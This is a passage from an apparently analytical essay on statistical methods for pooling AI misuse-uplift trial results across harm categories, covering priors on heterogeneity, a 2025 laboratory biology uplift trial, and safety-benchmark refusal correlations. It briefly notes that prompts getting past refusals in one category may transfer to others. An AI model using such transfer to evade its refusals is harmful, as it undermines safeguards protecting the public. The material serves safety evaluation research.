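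With two studies, the large *t* multiplier makes the intervals so wide that they are almost useless. In *Meta-analysis of two studies in the presence of heterogeneity*, Friede, Röver and colleagues (2016) tested the method on five pairs of trials in rare diseases. In one pair, both trials had found a statistically significant benefit, but the combined interval for the odds ratio ran from nearly 0 to 129.

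A more basic objection for evaluators of AI models is that Hartung–Knapp intervals describe μ, the average effect across categories, and no safety framework has a threshold for the average of cyber, chemistry and fraud. The method leaves the estimate of τ at zero, so the cyber estimate still shrinks all the way to 1.9. It works well for most meta-analysts, who want to estimate an average.

### Priors on the spread

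In a Bayesian analysis, the evaluator gives τ a prior distribution, updates it with the data, and averages the final estimate over all values of τ, weighted by their updated probabilities. The analysis therefore never treats τ as exactly zero, which is an advantage over the DerSimonian–Laird estimate.

The usual priors are highest at zero and decline from there. The half-normal falls off quickly, while the half-Cauchy, half of a bell-shaped curve with much heavier tails, gives very large values more probability. As a guide to choosing the scale, Friede and colleagues describe a τ of 0.25 as moderate for log odds ratios, 0.5 as substantial, 1 as large and 2 as very large. They recommend half-normal priors with a scale of 0.5 or 1. The prior with a scale of 0.5 has a median of 0.34 and puts 95% of its probability between 0.016 and 1.12. The median and both limits double when the scale is 1.

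In the simulations based on liver transplants, these priors gave the best balance between coverage, which is how often a 95% interval contains the true average, and length:

| Method | Six studies, τ = 0.5: coverage | Average length (log odds ratio) | Three studies, τ = 0.75: coverage | Average length (log odds ratio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary interval | 93.1% | 1.28 | 91.7% | 2.51 |
| Modified Hartung–Knapp | 98.0% | 1.71 | 99.9% | 5.58 |
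| Half-normal prior, scale 0.5 | 95.5% | 1.30 | 94.2% | 2.38 |
| Half-normal prior, scale 1 | 97.8% | 1.55 | 98.0% | 3.00 |
| Uniform prior, 0 to 4 | 99.0% | 1.91 | 100% | 4.84 |

With three studies, the upper end of a typical Hartung–Knapp interval was about 265 times the lower end on the odds-ratio scale. With the half-normal prior of scale 0.5, the upper end was about 11 times the lower end.

Friede and colleagues reached the same conclusion for pairs of studies. Their simulated studies had a standard error of at most 0.4, well under half that of the cyber trial. Even so, when both studies were of the smallest size, the DerSimonian–Laird estimate was zero 47% of the time at τ = 0.5 and 29% of the time at τ = 1. In the real examples, it was zero in four pairs out of five, including one where the two odds ratios, 0.27 and 0.13, differed by a factor of two. The half-normal priors gave intervals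 that were short enough to interpret and usually contained the true value. But coverage was good only when the true τ was in the range that was likely under the prior. With a scale of 0.5, coverage stayed good up to a τ of about 0.5 and dropped considerably beyond that.

So the prior works when it is roughly correct, and five categories cannot show whether it is. In the five-category example, the observed results are 55% as probable at τ = 1 as at τ = 0, and 15% as probable at τ = 2. Evidence this weak leaves much of the prior intact:

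| Prior on τ | Median of τ before the trials | Median of τ after the trials | Pooled cyber odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-normal, scale 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 2.3 |
| Half-normal, scale 1 | 0.67 | 0.46 | 2.7 |
| Half-Cauchy, scale 1 | 1.0 | 0.44 | 2.7 |
| Uniform, 0 to 4 | 2.0 | 0.68 | 3.3 |

A half-normal and a half-Cauchy prior with the same scale give visibly the same results here, so the scale matters more than the shape. A tight enough prior makes the trial results nearly irrelevant, as with the HiBayES prior on a small trial. *Borrowing of information across patient subgroups in a basket trial* used a half-normal prior with a scale of 0.125 for the standard hierarchical model in its simulations, which gives τ only a 5% chance of exceeding about 0.25. With that prior, the cyber odds ratio is 1.9, the same as with complete pooling.

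Weber, Hemmings and Koch (2018), in *How to use prior knowledge and still give new data a chance?*, warn about this in drug regulation, where companies want to use trials in adults to support approval for children. They found that conclusions depended heavily on the prior for heterogeneity. When the analysis also used a prior for the drug's effect based on the adult trials, the two priors could determine the conclusion whatever happened in the children's trial. They ask analysts to check beforehand that the new data could change the conclusion. An evaluator can easily do the same by calculating, before the trial, how many of the ten assisted hackers would have to succeed for the pooled estimate to cross the danger level. The trial is pointless if even ten successes would leave the estimate below that level.

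### Priors from past meta-analyses

Medical researchers can base a prior for τ² on past data instead of intuition. Rhodes and colleagues modelled how τ² varied among 6,492 meta-analyses from the Cochrane Database of Systematic Reviews, a large collection of reviews of medical treatments, and derived a distribution for the τ² to expect in a new meta-analysis. An analyst with only three trials, too few to estimate τ² well, can use this distribution as a prior.

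Rhodes and colleagues studied continuous outcomes, such as pain scores, measured in standard deviations. For a general medical question, their distribution for τ² has a median of 0.03 and a 95% range from 0.0002 to 5.16. The standard conversion to log odds ratios multiplies τ by about 1.8, which gives a median τ of about 0.3 and a range from 0.03 to 4. Turner and colleagues had earlier derived similar priors directly for log odds ratios. Even with this much data, the general prior is wide, and it is useful mainly when the analyst can narrow it to a particular kind of treatment and outcome.

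Typical τ² varies so much between medical fields that nobody should expect these priors to fit harm categories outside medicine, such as hacking and virology. Compared with heart disease, it was about an eighth as large in respiratory disease and ten times as large in cancer. That is a range of more than 80-fold, though the cancer figure came from only 24 meta-analyses and is very uncertain. The medical τ also describes only how much results vary between trials of similar treatments for the same condition, whereas an evaluator needs to know how much the effect of one AI model varies between different crimes.

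No comparable archive appears to exist for misuse trials, and the studies described so far are not enough to build one. Each entry would be a set of controlled trials that tested one AI model in several harm categories, with similar participants and outcomes. Gupta and colleagues provide one such set, covering four categories of weapons. Most earlier studies dealt with biology, so they could show how much biology trials vary but not how much biology differs from cyber.

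Waiting for more trials may not solve the problem either, because the spread probably depends on the model. A developer that trains heavily on code may produce one model with a large gap between cyber and chemistry, then another with a smaller gap. Results from old models would then give a poor prior for new ones. Developers could still start by publishing the four counts for every trial in every category, including the trials that found nothing.

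### When nobody succeeds

The simulations by Friede and colleagues mostly avoid the zero counts that hard proxy tasks tend to produce. Suppose that in a harder version of the five trials, no control participant succeeds. With the model, five people out of ten succeed in cyber, one in biology, none in chemistry, one in the radiological trial and two in fraud. In cyber, Fisher's test gives a one-sided *p*-value of 0.016. Adding one half to every count allows *Q* to be calculated, but the resulting variances are so large that *Q* is only 1.6 (*p* = 0.81). The estimate of τ is zero again, and every category gets an odds ratio of 5.0, including chemistry, where all 20 participants failed.

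Gronsbell, McCaw and colleagues (2025), in *Exact Inference for Random Effects Meta-Analyses for Small, Sparse Data*, caution that such corrections and leaving out trials without events can each invalidate the results. A hierarchical model of the counts avoids both, but it still needs a prior on τ. Pateras, Nikolakopoulos and Roes (2020), in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in a sparse‐event meta‐analysis*, compared 12 such priors. They simulated meta-analyses of two, four or six trials, with either 5 to 10 or 40 to 50 patients in each arm and control-arm success rates of 5%, 10% or 30%. The smaller trials are very close in size to a typical uplift trial.

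The half-normal prior with a scale of 1, one of the two that Friede and colleagues recommend, gave intervals here that were too wide when the trials were alike or events were rare, and much too narrow when τ was 1. Priors that favoured large values of τ were no better. They exaggerated the average effect, because a large τ makes the trials' weights more nearly equal and so gives more influence to small trials with no events in the control arm. All 12 priors gave biased estimates of τ.

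Pateras and colleagues also reanalysed three trials of immunoglobulin for a rare nerve disease, with 36 patients in total. In one trial nobody improved in either arm, and in another nobody improved on placebo. The median estimate of the odds ratio ranged from about 10 to 26 depending on the prior for τ, and the width of the interval changed too.

Their preferred prior is uniform on the logarithm of τ², between −10 and 10. It puts a lot of probability near τ = 0 but allows values up to almost 150, and it gave the most reliable intervals overall. They judged it by how well it estimated the average effect, though, so an evaluator who needs separate estimates for each category should be wary of it. Despite its wide range, it is one of the priors that most strongly favor treating all harms alike. In the original five-category example, it starts with a 36% probability that τ is below 0.25, and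 the five trials raise this to about 71%. The cyber odds ratio moves down to 2.2, lower than under any prior in the table above.

### Reporting a range

Since neither the trials nor past research can determine τ, an evaluator should show the estimates at several values, from moderate to very large. In the earlier table for the five categories, the chemical odds ratio stays below 2 at every value of τ, so a reader can mostly ignore the choice of τ for that category, but the cyber result depends on it.

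For a decision, the most useful number is the value of τ at which the verdict changes. Suppose the developer has promised extra safeguards if the pooled cyber odds ratio reaches 3. The ratio reaches 3 when τ is about 0.67, which means that 95% of categories have a true odds ratio within a factor of 3.7 of the centre. The developer and its critics can then argue about whether harms differ by that much, a question for experts in hacking and chemistry as well as statisticians. The evaluator should fix the danger level, here an odds ratio of 3, before the trial. Otherwise the developer can choose a convenient value of τ afterwards.

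Adding a few more categories would not be enough to show how much they differ. With ten people in each arm, the *Q* test needs about 28 categories to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference if the true τ is 1, and about 270 if it is 0.5. When τ is 1, estimating it from 30 categories would typically give a 95% interval from 0.5 to 1.6, and 100 categories would narrow that to 0.7 to 1.3. *Evolution of Heterogeneity (I2) Estimates and Their 95% Confidence Intervals* gives a similar rule of thumb from large medical meta-analyses, where I² tended to fluctuate considerably until there were roughly 500 events and 15 trials. The five-category example has 31 successes and five trials, and at the same success rate, 500 successes would take about 1,600 participants.

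Using forty people in each arm instead of ten would raise the test's power at τ = 1 from 30% to 74%. But five categories would still be too small a sample of harms to estimate τ precisely. Even if every trial's result were exact, five categories with a true τ of 1 would typically give an interval for τ from 0.6 to 2.9. That uncertainty would no longer matter, because each category's own result would be precise enough to use without borrowing from the others.

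## What pooling did in a large laboratory trial

In the summer of 2025, the research nonprofit Active Site ran the largest laboratory uplift trial so far, which Hong and colleagues reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Each arm had nearly eight times as many people as in the five-category example, but the trial still had too few successes for its main comparison. The analysts therefore used partial pooling across five tasks within a single harm category, biology. The estimated effect of the AI models was below 1 in the planned analysis and above 1 in the pooled analysis of the same participants.

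The 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, worked alone in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to have the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers off. The other 76 had only the internet. The five tasks, which used low-risk materials, were accurate pipetting (a warm-up), keeping cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), producing a harmless virus, and measuring RNA. The middle three formed the core sequence because someone trying to make a virus would need all of them.

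### The planned results

The primary outcome was success at all three core tasks.

| Outcome | Assisted successes (of 77) | Control successes (of 76) | Risk ratio (95% interval) | One-sided Fisher *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) | 0.76 |
| Pipetting | 63 (82%) | 59 (78%) | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) | 0.33 |
| Cell culture | 53 (69%) | 42 (55%) | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) | 0.059 |
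| Molecular cloning | 12 (16%) | 14 (18%) | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) | 0.75 |
| Virus production | 14 (18%) | 9 (12%) | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) | 0.19 |
| RNA measurement | 8 (10%) | 5 (7%) | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) | 0.29 |

Cell culture came closest to a clear effect. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of the assisted arm and 62.5% of the control arm succeeded (*p* = 0.025). A Bonferroni correction for the four tasks listed in the plan as secondary outcomes would raise the *p*-value to 0.10. Hong and colleagues chose not to correct, reasoning that each task reflects a distinct laboratory skill. That is reasonable, but it fits poorly with their later decision to treat the five effects as draws from one distribution.

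The trial was large enough to detect the difference its designers expected. They predicted that 18.8% of controls and 40.4% of assisted participants would finish the core sequence, and about 75 people in each arm would have given a 90% chance of detecting that difference. Their predictions were too high, and so were those of outside forecasters. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people before the results were known. The median forecasts were 12% for controls and 27% for assisted participants. Virologists were the least accurate, with medians of 30% and 40%.

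Two tasks caused most of the shortfall. The designers had expected 58.5% of controls to succeed at cloning and 42% at virus production, but only 18% and 12% did. With so few controls succeeding, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2 for the core sequence and a 73% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 3.

### The model fitted afterwards

Hong and colleagues turned to partial pooling because of these low completion rates, so the model was not part of their plan. They used every participant's result on every task, 765 successes and failures in all. In outline, the chance that participant *i* succeeds at task *t* is:

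*y*<sub>*it*</sub> ~ Bernoulli(*p*<sub>*it*</sub>), with logit(*p*<sub>*it*</sub>) = α<sub>*t*</sub> + *u*<sub>*i*</sub> + θ<sub>*t*</sub>*x*<sub>*i*</sub>

θ<sub>*t*</sub> ~ N(μ, τ²)

*u*<sub>*i*</sub> ~ N(0, σ²)

Here *x*<sub>*i*</sub> is 1 for an assisted participant and 0 for a control, and α<sub>*t*</sub> and θ<sub>*t*</sub> are the task's difficulty and the effect of the AI models, as in the earlier model for small counts. The new term, *u*<sub>*i*</sub>, is the participant's general aptitude. Without it, the model would treat the 153 participants as 765 different people.

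The priors were "weakly informative", so they discouraged absurd values without favouring a narrow range. The methods section does not give their scales, although the code is public. Five tasks provide as little information about τ as five categories do, so the scale of its prior may well have affected the results.

After fitting the model, the team used it to simulate successes and failures and calculated risk ratios from them. For the core sequence, the estimated ratio was 1.32 (95% interval 0.69 to 2.35), with a 78% probability that the true ratio is above 1. For a new task of the same general kind, attempted by new people, the estimate was 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62), with an 86% probability that the ratio is above 1. Both estimates are means of skewed distributions, so they are slightly above the middle of their intervals on a ratio scale.

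Pooling made the interval for the core sequence about half as wide on the log scale. Nearly all of the gain came at the lower end, which rose from 0.24 to 0.69, while the upper end fell only from 2.62 to 2.35. The narrower interval is much less useful to a safety evaluator than it sounds, because the upper end shows how dangerous the models could be.

Active Site's summary for general readers, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, reports the 5% and 7% completion rates and then puts uplift for the average novice "between 0.69x and 2.4x", without explaining that this range comes from the later statistical model. A reader would naturally take it for the margin of error on the planned comparison.

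### How the estimate crossed 1

Most of the change in the estimate, from 0.79 to 1.32, probably came from using different data rather than from shrinkage. The planned analysis counts only whether each person finished all three core tasks, and just nine people did. If one more assisted participant and one fewer control had finished, the ratio would have been 1.23. The model instead uses 279 successes on separate tasks, and the assisted arm was ahead on four of the five tasks.

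A rough calculation without pooling also gives a ratio above 1. If success at each core task were independent of success at the others, the risk ratio for finishing all three would be the product of the three separate ratios, 1.25 × 0.85 × 1.54, or about 1.6. The observed ratio was lower because the successes overlapped less in the assisted arm. Four of the 14 assisted participants who produced virus completed the whole sequence, compared with five of the nine controls who produced virus.

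A gap of that size could easily be chance (a one-sided Fisher test gives p = 0.20), and the model effectively treats it as chance because it assumes aptitude works the same way in both arms. But the smaller overlap would be real if AI help got weaker participants through one hard task without making them better at the next. In that case, the planned outcome would describe the danger better than the model does, since a person who completes only some of the steps has not made a virus. Nine finishers are too few to tell which explanation is right.

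Hong and colleagues also fitted models that estimated each task's effect independently. The pooled effects from these models were broadly consistent with those from the hierarchical model, which is further evidence that the overall result did not depend on sharing information between tasks. The estimates for individual tasks did change, however.

Cloning was the only task where the assisted arm did worse. If we apply the simple shrinkage formula to the published success rates and ignore the participant effects, the odds ratio for cloning rises from 0.82 to 1.02 when τ is 0.5, to 1.2 when τ is 0.25 and to 1.4 when τ is zero. Whether the models appear to have helped or hindered people at cloning therefore depends on how much we assume laboratory tasks differ.

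### Cross-validation scores

The team chose among its models by leave-one-out cross-validation. This method fits a model to all the results except one and takes the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the omitted result. The model's score is the sum of these logarithms, with each result left out in turn, and a score closer to zero is better. Software approximates this sum without refitting the model hundreds of times.

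| Model | Score | Standard error | Average probability given to the missing result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant effects, tasks pooled | −309.0 | 15.6 | 66.8% |
| Participant effects, tasks independent | −310.8 | 15.9 | 66.6% |
| No participant effects, tasks pooled | −362.7 | 15.9 | 62.2% |
| No participant effects, tasks independent | −364.9 | 16.3 | 62.1% |

The last column converts each score into a geometric average over the 765 results. Pooling the tasks improved this average by about a fifth of a percentage point. Adding participant effects improved it by more than four points, so knowing how someone did on the other tasks was far more useful than knowing how much the AI models had helped on other tasks.

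Judging whether pooling's 1.8-point advantage is real requires the standard error of the difference between the two models' scores, which Hong and colleagues do not report. The standard errors near 16 describe how much each model's total would vary with a new set of results. Most of that variation affects both models alike, because the same people are hard for both to predict, so it largely cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. The standard error of the difference would probably be much smaller than 16, but by a common rule of thumb any difference below 4 is minor anyway.

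The test also doesn't check the estimate of 1.42, which is for a task the model has not seen. Dropping one person's result on cloning still leaves 152 other results on cloning, so the scores measure how well a model predicts tasks it has already seen. Checking the estimate would mean leaving out one whole task at a time and predicting it from the other four, and with only five tasks that check would be very crude.

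### One data set on three scales

A standard random-effects analysis of the published success rates gives a pooled risk ratio of only 1.11. Part of the gap between 1.11 and 1.42 comes from the scale used to measure the effect, which matters whenever tasks differ in difficulty.

Pooling on a given scale means assuming that effects are most alike on that scale. In the trial's planning figures, the success rate rises from 18.8% to 40.4%, which is an increase of 21.6 percentage points, a risk ratio of 2.1 and an odds ratio of 2.9. When only 6.6% of controls succeed, the same percentage-point increase would raise the success rate to 28%, the same risk ratio would raise it to 14%, and the same odds ratio would raise it to 17%.

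| | Risk ratio | Odds ratio | Risk difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled effect (95% interval) | 1.11 (0.98–1.27) | 1.40 (0.97–2.03) | 4.3 points (−0.8 to 9.4) |
| Weight on pipetting | 66% | 22% | 16% |
| Weight on cell culture | 27% | 32% | 11% |
| Weight on cloning | 3% | 19% | 18% |
| Weight on virus production | 3% | 17% | 21% |
| Weight on RNA measurement | 1% | 10% | 34% |
| *Q* (4 degrees of freedom) | 2.9 | 2.3 | 2.9 |

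*Q* is below its expected value of 4 on every scale, so the usual estimate of τ is zero and the analysis reduces to complete pooling.

The pooled risk ratio is low because pipetting, a warm-up exercise and the task least relevant to making a virus, gets two-thirds of the weight. Most people in both arms managed it, which makes its risk ratio very precise and therefore heavily weighted. With 78% of controls succeeding, even a perfect score in the assisted arm would give a ratio of only 1.29. Without pipetting, the pooled risk ratio is 1.23, while the pooled odds ratio barely changes, from 1.40 to 1.43.

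The pooled odds ratio of 1.40 is close to the model's 1.42 only by coincidence, because the model's figure is a risk ratio. Applied to the control arm's success rates, an odds ratio of 1.40 gives risk ratios from 1.07 for pipetting to 1.37 for RNA measurement, with a simple average of 1.24. The model's figure is probably higher than 1.24 because it averages over hypothetical tasks and people, allows for tasks where the effect is much larger than usual, and is a mean, which the long upper tail pulls upward.

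Predicting the effect on a new task also requires an estimate of its difficulty, which the statistical model bases on five tasks with control success rates between 7% and 78%. A risk ratio of 1.42 may be impossible for an easy task, since success rates can't exceed 100%, and for a very hard task it may mean only a handful of extra successes in a thousand attempts. An evaluator would do better to report the predicted success rates with and without the AI models, for a stated level of difficulty.

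These random-effects calculations are only a check, because they assume that the five results are independent, which they are not. If success at cloning had been unrelated to success at virus production, about four people would have succeeded at both, but nine did. Some of this link comes from the 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions, because few of them completed anything after the pipetting.

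When the same people do every task, all five estimates shift in the same direction if one arm happens to get abler participants. If the five log odds ratios had a correlation of 0.3, the standard error of their average would be about 1.5 times as large, and the interval around 1.40 would widen from 0.97–2.03 to roughly 0.8–2.4. The expected value of *Q* with no real differences would also fall from 4 to 2.8, so a low *Q* would be even weaker evidence that the effects are alike. The participant-level model accounts for this dependence, which is a better reason to prefer it than its cross-validation score.

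### Whether the five tasks were exchangeable

These five tasks belonged to one field and the same people did them all, as in the written tasks of OpenAI's 2024 study. Everyone also worked in the same laboratory, and blinded assessors applied fixed criteria. But the trial's designers expected the effects to differ across tasks. Their planning figures imply odds ratios of 1.2 for cell culture, 2.4 for virus production and 4.2 for cloning, so they could not have treated the tasks as exchangeable.

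The designers were wrong about the order of the tasks, since cloning had the lowest ratio. Supporters of pooling could fairly take this as a reason to distrust such expectations and treat the tasks as exchangeable. A regression that adjusted for the designers' expectations would have pulled the cloning estimate in the wrong direction.

Later work suggests a specific reason for the cloning result. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) examined chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. Before any cloning, participants had to choose suitable materials and a method, which they could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis recorded 56 assisted participants as having requested the right materials. By their last attempt, only 29 were using a combination that could have worked, and 12 of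 those succeeded. The success rate at the hands-on stage could therefore have been as high as 41%, not the 21% implied by the original records.

Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that wrong advice from the AI models explains part of the low success rate, and that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. Errors in the assisted arm do not by themselves show that the models were worse than a web search, because controls had to make the same choices. The finding matters for pooling because better advice on cloning alone would make the spread between tasks differ from one model to the next.

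Results on one task also depended on the others. Participants could choose what to work on, had to succeed at cell culture before attempting virus production, and received the RNA task only in the 23rd session. Those who finished a task early with the models' help had more time for the rest. The assisted arm also gained access to newer models during the trial, including GPT-5 in August, so some of the later work was done with different tools. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the order, timing and choice of tasks prevent a clean estimate of the effect on any single task. Partial pooling cannot fix this, because it assumes each task's effect is meaningful and then averages the effects.

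For the same reason, the upper limit of 2.62 applies only to tasks like these. Hong and colleagues say it rules out larger effects for the average task, which is fair for hands-on work by novices with mid-2025 models, but not for all of biology. On computer-based tasks, Zhang and colleagues found that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate.

### Measuring progress within a task

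Hong and colleagues also got more information from the trial without pooling tasks. In an exploratory analysis, they divided the four tasks after pipetting into steps and recorded how far each person got. They fitted a separate model to each task, so cloning results could not affect the estimate for cell culture. The probability that the AI models helped people get further ranged from 81% to 96%. This evidence was at least as strong as the evidence from pooling, and it did not depend on the tasks being alike.

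The assisted arm was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps, but that count exaggerates the evidence because anyone who reaches the fourth step of a task has also passed the first three. Progress is also a weaker outcome than success, since a novice who gets further but still fails has not made anything. Hong and colleagues argue, however, that such a person may be more likely to succeed eventually. Within one harm category, an evaluator could reasonably use progress as the main outcome for each task and pooling as a secondary analysis, with participant effects in both.

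The completion rate alone would be hard to rely on even in a much larger trial. After learning the results, the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues gave a median forecast of a 7% completion rate for the assisted arm in a repeat of the trial with 2026 models. Detecting a rise from 5% to 7% with 80% power would take about 1,700 people in each arm. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models and employs one of the trial's senior authors, estimates that the 2025 trial cost $1.9 million and recommends running such trials about twice a year.

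No repeat of the trial appears to have been published yet. Anyone designing one could decide in advance most of what was left open in 2025, including the scale for pooling, the prior on τ and whether an easy warm-up counts toward the average. They could also recruit separate participants for some of the tasks, which would cost more but would show how much the similarity between tasks depends on the same people doing them all.

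## Are cyber, biological and other harms alike enough to inform one another?

The five tasks in the 2025 laboratory trial shared a laboratory, participants and a branch of science, whereas trials in cyber and chemistry may share only the AI model. No published analysis appears to pool uplift across cyber, biological and chemical harm, so nobody has been able to check such pooled estimates against larger trials. Evidence on how alike these harms are has to come from studies with other aims.

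Partial pooling needs exchangeable categories to be valid and a fairly small τ to be useful, and either condition can hold without the other. If exchangeable categories differ enormously, a good analysis would share very little information between them. Categories can also be fairly similar but not exchangeable, for example if the developer has weakened the model's hacking skills and left everything else alone.

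### General ability and refusal training

The main argument for borrowing across categories is that the same AI model is tested in every one. If it gets better at reading technical papers, planning and spotting errors, it should become more useful to both hackers and chemists. Training also increasingly covers many fields at once. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes training the Chinese developer's October 2026 model jointly on hundreds of kinds of task, and reports "consistent gains in every domain".

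Refusals are a second shared influence. Developers train models to decline many kinds of harmful requests, and a prompt that gets past the refusals in one category may work in another. The best data on this come from Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), two of them from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*. They put the 5,255 questions in eight safety benchmarks to 192 language models and analysed the answers with item response theory, which examiners use to score exams.

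The method estimates an ability *s*<sub>*m*</sub> for each AI model *m*. Each question *i* gets a difficulty *b*<sub>*i*</sub> and a discrimination *a*<sub>*i*</sub>, which is how sharply the question separates models of higher and lower ability:

P(safe answer) = 1 / (1 + exp[−*a*<sub>*i*</sub>(*s*<sub>*m*</sub> − *b*<sub>*i*</sub>)])

The team fitted each benchmark separately, which gave every AI model eight ability estimates. Using the 134 models with complete scores, they then looked for a few underlying traits, called factors, that could explain the correlations among these estimates. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69%, and three explained 77%. The team named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, but cautioned that the names are only summaries and that the data do not clearly favor either two factors or three.

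AI models' results on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, two collections of harmful requests, had a correlation of 0.89. A model that is stricter than most on one is very likely to be stricter on the other, so refusal seems to be partly a general tendency. The stricter models also tended to refuse harmless requests that looked harmful.

The habit is less general than that correlation suggests. Of the five benchmarks designed to test refusal of harmful requests, only three belong to the refusal factor. Do-Not-Answer groups with truthfulness, which is almost unrelated to refusal strictness (a correlation of 0.01), and AdvBench groups with a set of health questions. Scoring methods may partly explain these groupings, since language models judged all four benchmarks in the refusal factor, simple text matching scored both in the contextual-harm factor, and smaller trained programs scored both in the truthfulness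 factor. Uplift trials could mislead in the same way if two categories looked alike because the same experts graded both.

Shared refusals are also irrelevant to many uplift trials, because evaluators often turn refusals off to measure what a determined attacker could get from the model, as OpenAI did for the experts in its 2024 study. Shared refusal training is therefore a stronger argument for pooling attack success rates than for pooling uplift results.

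### Correlation across AI models

A perfect correlation between categories would not show that an AI model gives similar uplift in both. Suppose four AI models have log odds ratios of 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5 in chemistry, and 2, 2.5, 3 and 3.5 in cyber. The correlation is exactly 1, but each model's odds ratio is more than seven times as large in cyber as in chemistry. An evaluator who pulled each model's two estimates toward each other would be wrong about all four models.

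To see why, write the effect of AI model *m* in category *j* as a sum:

θ<sub>*mj*</sub> = *g*<sub>*m*</sub> + *c*<sub>*j*</sub> + *e*<sub>*mj*</sub>

Here *g* is the AI model's general helpfulness, *c* is a lasting difference between categories, and *e* is a strength or weakness specific to one AI model in one category. If the three parts vary independently, the correlation between two categories across AI models is Var(*g*) / [Var(*g*) + Var(*e*)], which doesn't depend on *c* because *c* is the same for every AI model. When an evaluator tests a single AI model, *g* is instead the same in every category, so τ² is Var(*c*) + Var(*e*).

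Fonseca Rivera and colleagues could not have detected *c* because they fitted each benchmark separately and assumed that abilities on it were centred on zero. This approach is sensible for comparing AI models, but it removes any difference in level between benchmarks. The benchmarks also mix many harms, so none of the three factors corresponds to cyber, biology or chemistry. The study had no human participants.

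The correlation also depends on which AI models are in the sample. The models in that study ranged from a billion parameters to about a trillion, and this wide range inflates Var(*g*). If Var(*g*) is 4 and Var(*e*) is 1, the correlation is 0.8. Among a few leading models of similar general ability, Var(*g*) might be only 0.25. With Var(*e*) still at 1, the correlation would fall to 0.2, even though the relationship between the categories hasn't changed.

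A finding in Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, looks like support for pooling but has the same limitation. They studied how well benchmarks rank AI models that work as agents, carrying out tasks with software tools. Spreading the same number of tasks across nine benchmarks instead of one raised the projected reliability of the ranking from 0.44 to 0.75. In simplified form, their measure is:

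reliability = Var(*g*) / [Var(*g*) + Var(*e*)/*n* + other error]

where *n* is the number of benchmarks. Using more benchmarks helps because it averages out each AI model's peculiar strengths, which count as error when the aim is an overall ranking. A safety evaluator wants to find those strengths. An AI model that is unremarkable overall and exceptional at hacking has a large *e* in cyber, and averaging would remove it.

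Kimi K3, the predecessor of Kimi K3.1 Pro, may be uneven in the other direction. A Fortune headline (2026) placed it near the level of Anthropic's Claude Fable. But The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3 was far behind the leading US models when AISI and its American counterpart tested it on offensive cyber tasks. The Decoder suggests distillation, or training one AI model on the outputs of another, as a possible reason.

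### From the AI model's ability to a person's success

Uplift also depends on who uses the AI model and what they could do without it. A cyberattack takes place on computers, so an AI model with the right tools can do nearly all of it, and the user's skill may hardly matter. Someone growing a virus still has to keep cells alive by hand. As AI models improve, the odds ratio in cyber could rise almost without limit while the need for laboratory skill limits the odds ratio in biology. The true effects would then form two clusters, which a single normal distribution would describe badly.

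Gupta and colleagues, many of whom work at Amazon, came closest to a direct comparison by testing one AI model on four categories of weapon under a common protocol. Only the radiological plans met the test for material uplift. The results were least concerning for biology, which most earlier studies had focused on. Gupta and colleagues conclude that "each domain must be evaluated independently".

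Their data support a weaker conclusion. The tests they describe compare groups within a category, and getting one significant result and three non-significant ones does not show that the four effects differ. A real effect of equal size in every category could easily produce that pattern. The surprise about biology even slightly supports exchangeability, because researchers who had expected biology to stand out did not know the order of the effects in advance.

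The study offers more convincing evidence that different harms are hard to put on one scale. Experts rated the AI model's instruction as expert-level or better in 69% of chemical plans but only 19% of biological ones. That gap is too large to be chance, but separate panels of 12 technical experts rated the chemical and biological plans, so stricter grading by the biological panel could explain some of it. The tasks also differed. The nuclear scenario involved obtaining and smuggling material, with ten times the budget of the other three, and its participants needed no science background.

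Even identical ratings could lead to opposite verdicts. For one of their criteria, Gupta and colleagues compared the estimated chance that a plan would deliver a weapon with how often past plots had got that far:

| Category | Estimated chance of delivery with the AI model | Threshold from past cases | Above threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 11% | 55% | No |
| Biological | 7% | 26% | No |
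| Radiological | 23% | 7% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 8% | 17% | No |

The chemical figure of 11% would have exceeded the radiological threshold, but it is only a fifth of the chemical threshold. No clear threshold would apply to an average over the four categories. The thresholds themselves have problems, since the radiological one rests on three cases out of 42. Still, any evaluator who pools such ratings first has to decide what an equal rating means in each category. Odds ratios against a control arm avoid part of this difficulty because each category has its own baseline.

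### Safeguards aimed at one category

Developers sometimes make categories different on purpose. Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, the numbers that define the model, after which it could not recall them. It therefore removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results on the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws:

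| AI model | Tasks solved | Odds of solving a task |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (predecessor) | 33.3% | 0.5 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% | 4.3 |
| Version trained without the cuts | 90.5% | 9.5 |

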